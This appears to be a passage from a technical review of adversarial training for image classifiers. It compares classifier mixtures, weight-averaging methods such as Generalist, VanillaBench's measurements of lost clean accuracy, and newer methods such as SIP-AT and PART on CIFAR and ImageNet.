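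The two classifiers can also be viewed as parallel branches of one network with fixed weights. Such a network can be fairly accurate and robust without information about which images are attacked. The branches share no weights, so their gradients cannot conflict. But the network still needs a way to choose which branch to rely on, and the mixture's accuracy remained 3.3 points below the standard classifier's on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.3 points below it on CIFAR-100.

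The bound would carry over only partly to object detectors. Two SSDs with the same default boxes could mix their class probabilities for each box, and the same margin would protect the labels. Box coordinates have no such threshold, so if an attack moved the standard detector's box by 100 pixels, a mixture with 30% weight on that detector would move the final box by 30 pixels.

### Averaging two networks into one

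*Generalist* combines the weights themselves, so the finished classifier is no larger than an ordinary one. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, train two learners with the same architecture, one on clean images and the other on adversarial images. A third set of weights, the global learner, follows a moving average of the two:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\left(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

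Here $\gamma$ is the share given to the adversarial learner, and it can change during training. The average takes about 700 updates to replace half of its old value.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method. In its CIFAR experiments, training lasts 120 epochs. For the first 75, the two learners train independently and the global learner only follows them. After that, both learners restart from the global weights every five epochs. At the end, the developer keeps only the global learner.

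The table compares the version with one clean and one adversarial learner with two kinds of ordinary training. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8 on CIFAR and 4 on ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Adversarial training | Clean and adversarial losses, equal weight | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.3 / 44.4 | 87.3 / 40.1 | 89.1 / 46.1 |
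| WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.3 / 46.1 | 89.3 / 44.8 | 91.0 / 52.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.1 / 23.9 | 60.9 / 19.2 | 63.0 / 24.0 |
| WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 57.7 / 25.6 | 63.8 / 23.0 | 66.7 / 26.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0 / 35.0 | – | 65.5 / 35.9 |

The equal-weight column is the more informative comparison because that method also trains one network on both clean and adversarial images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Generalist scored 1.8 points higher than equal-weight training on clean images and 6.0 points higher under AutoAttack. A single ResNet-18 can therefore be both more accurate and more robust than ordinary joint training makes it.

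It is less clear that separating the learners caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues note that averaging weights during training can itself raise both clean and robust accuracy. Their two learners also use different learning rates and weight decay, and they trained the other methods with each method's public code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separation. A stricter test would give the equal-weight network the same moving average and comparable hyperparameter tuning.

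Averaging does not remove gradient conflict either. Suppose both learners start from weights $\theta$ and each takes one step of size $s$. The average of their new weights is

$$\tfrac12\left[(\theta-s\,g_{\text{clean}})+(\theta-s\,g_{\text{adv}})\right]=\theta-\tfrac{s}{2}\left(g_{\text{clean}}+g_{\text{adv}}\right)$$

This is the same as one step of joint training with equally weighted losses. The two methods diverge only after several steps, when each learner computes its gradients at its own weights. Even then, averaging cannot eliminate a real trade-off. In the one-weight example with a clean minimum at 1 and an adversarial minimum at −1, fully trained learners would average to 0, the same compromise that joint training reaches.

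The learners also have to stay fairly similar, since the average of two very different networks may be good at neither task. Restarting them from shared weights keeps them similar. Wang and colleagues varied the interval between restarts in a version with three learners. Restarting every epoch left the learners too little time to specialise, and restarting every seven epochs made the global learner slightly worse than restarting every five.

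The third learner in that version trains against attacks that limit the overall length of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adding it raised accuracy under such attacks from 58.1% to 63.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 89.1% to 88.0% and accuracy under the per-pixel attack from 46.1% to 43.2%. On CIFAR-100, the latter two accuracies fell by at most 0.3 points, so adding a learner does not always reduce accuracy on the other tasks by much.

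Both papers prove an upper bound on the global learner's expected error, and this bound falls as the separate learners improve. The proof assumes that the losses are convex in the weights, which is not true of neural networks, so the experiments are better evidence. Training one network jointly on clean and adversarial images can give similar results. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 that Waseda and colleagues trained this way scored 1.3 points lower than Generalist's on clean images but 2.9 points higher under AutoAttack.

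### The price across published classifiers

Papers on robustness usually compare a new classifier with earlier robust ones, which hides how much clean accuracy it gives up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. It compares each one's clean accuracy with that of the best standard classifier on the same dataset and that of a standard network with a matching architecture.

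| Dataset and budget | Robust classifiers | Mean gap to the best standard classifier | Mean gap to a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 per pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 classifiers) |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per pixel | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, 4 per pixel | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

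The matched gap better estimates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best standard classifiers often have stronger architectures. But 94 of the matches use a related architecture, since no standard accuracy was available for the exact one.

Bunzel appears to have used a CIFAR-10 baseline for one of these proxies on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 classifier scores 75.13% on clean images, and Bunzel reports a matched gap of 20.21 points. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the figure Bunzel uses for the same proxy on CIFAR-10. A typical matched network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high. The average for exact matches is 14.0 points, but it covers only ten classifiers.

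The averages also include many older classifiers. The ten most robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, 5.9 points below the best standard classifier's 99.5%. Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest gap, 4.27 points, but that is the gap for adaptive smoothing, which scored 95.23%. The 95.19% reported for MixedNUTS gives a gap of 4.31 points, and both gaps round to 4.3. On ImageNet, the smallest gap is 9.5 points, which is consistent with MixedNUTS's score.

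MeanSparse, a single network, is the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. MixedNUTS is 1.6 points more accurate on clean images but 5.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

Some captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 classifier exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the average in the tables is 87.5%. The tables are more reliable, apart from the doubtful CIFAR-100 baseline. Bunzel notes that the newest classifier on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the comparison does not cover more recent methods.

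### Newer claims of gains on both measures

Several papers report that newer training methods improve accuracy on both clean and attacked images. *Generalist++* reports gains on all three datasets, and *ExGrad* (2026) reports them on CIFAR-100. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) report that protecting the most important pixels during training raises clean accuracy while maintaining or improving robustness.

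The SIP-AT method makes an ordinary adversarial image and then undoes the changes to the protected pixels. A person can mark those pixels, or an adversarially trained network can select them. The network selects the smallest set of pixels that accounts for half of the total size of its gradient with respect to the image. The new classifier can learn non-robust features from the protected pixels because the training attack never reverses those features.

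A real attacker can change every pixel, including the protected ones. If a feature lies entirely within the protected pixels, training treats it as perfectly robust, even if an attacker could easily reverse it. Redgrave and Czajka tested their classifiers with AutoAttack at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found the largest improvements at the small budgets. This is consistent with SIP-AT preserving features that survive a small attack but not a large one.

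Gains of this kind do not always carry over to other experiments. PART, a 2024 method designed to improve the same trade-off, keeps the full budget for important pixels and reduces it for the others. A ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained with PART on CIFAR-10 scored 83.1% on clean images and 41.2% under AutoAttack, both lower than the scores from ordinary adversarial training.
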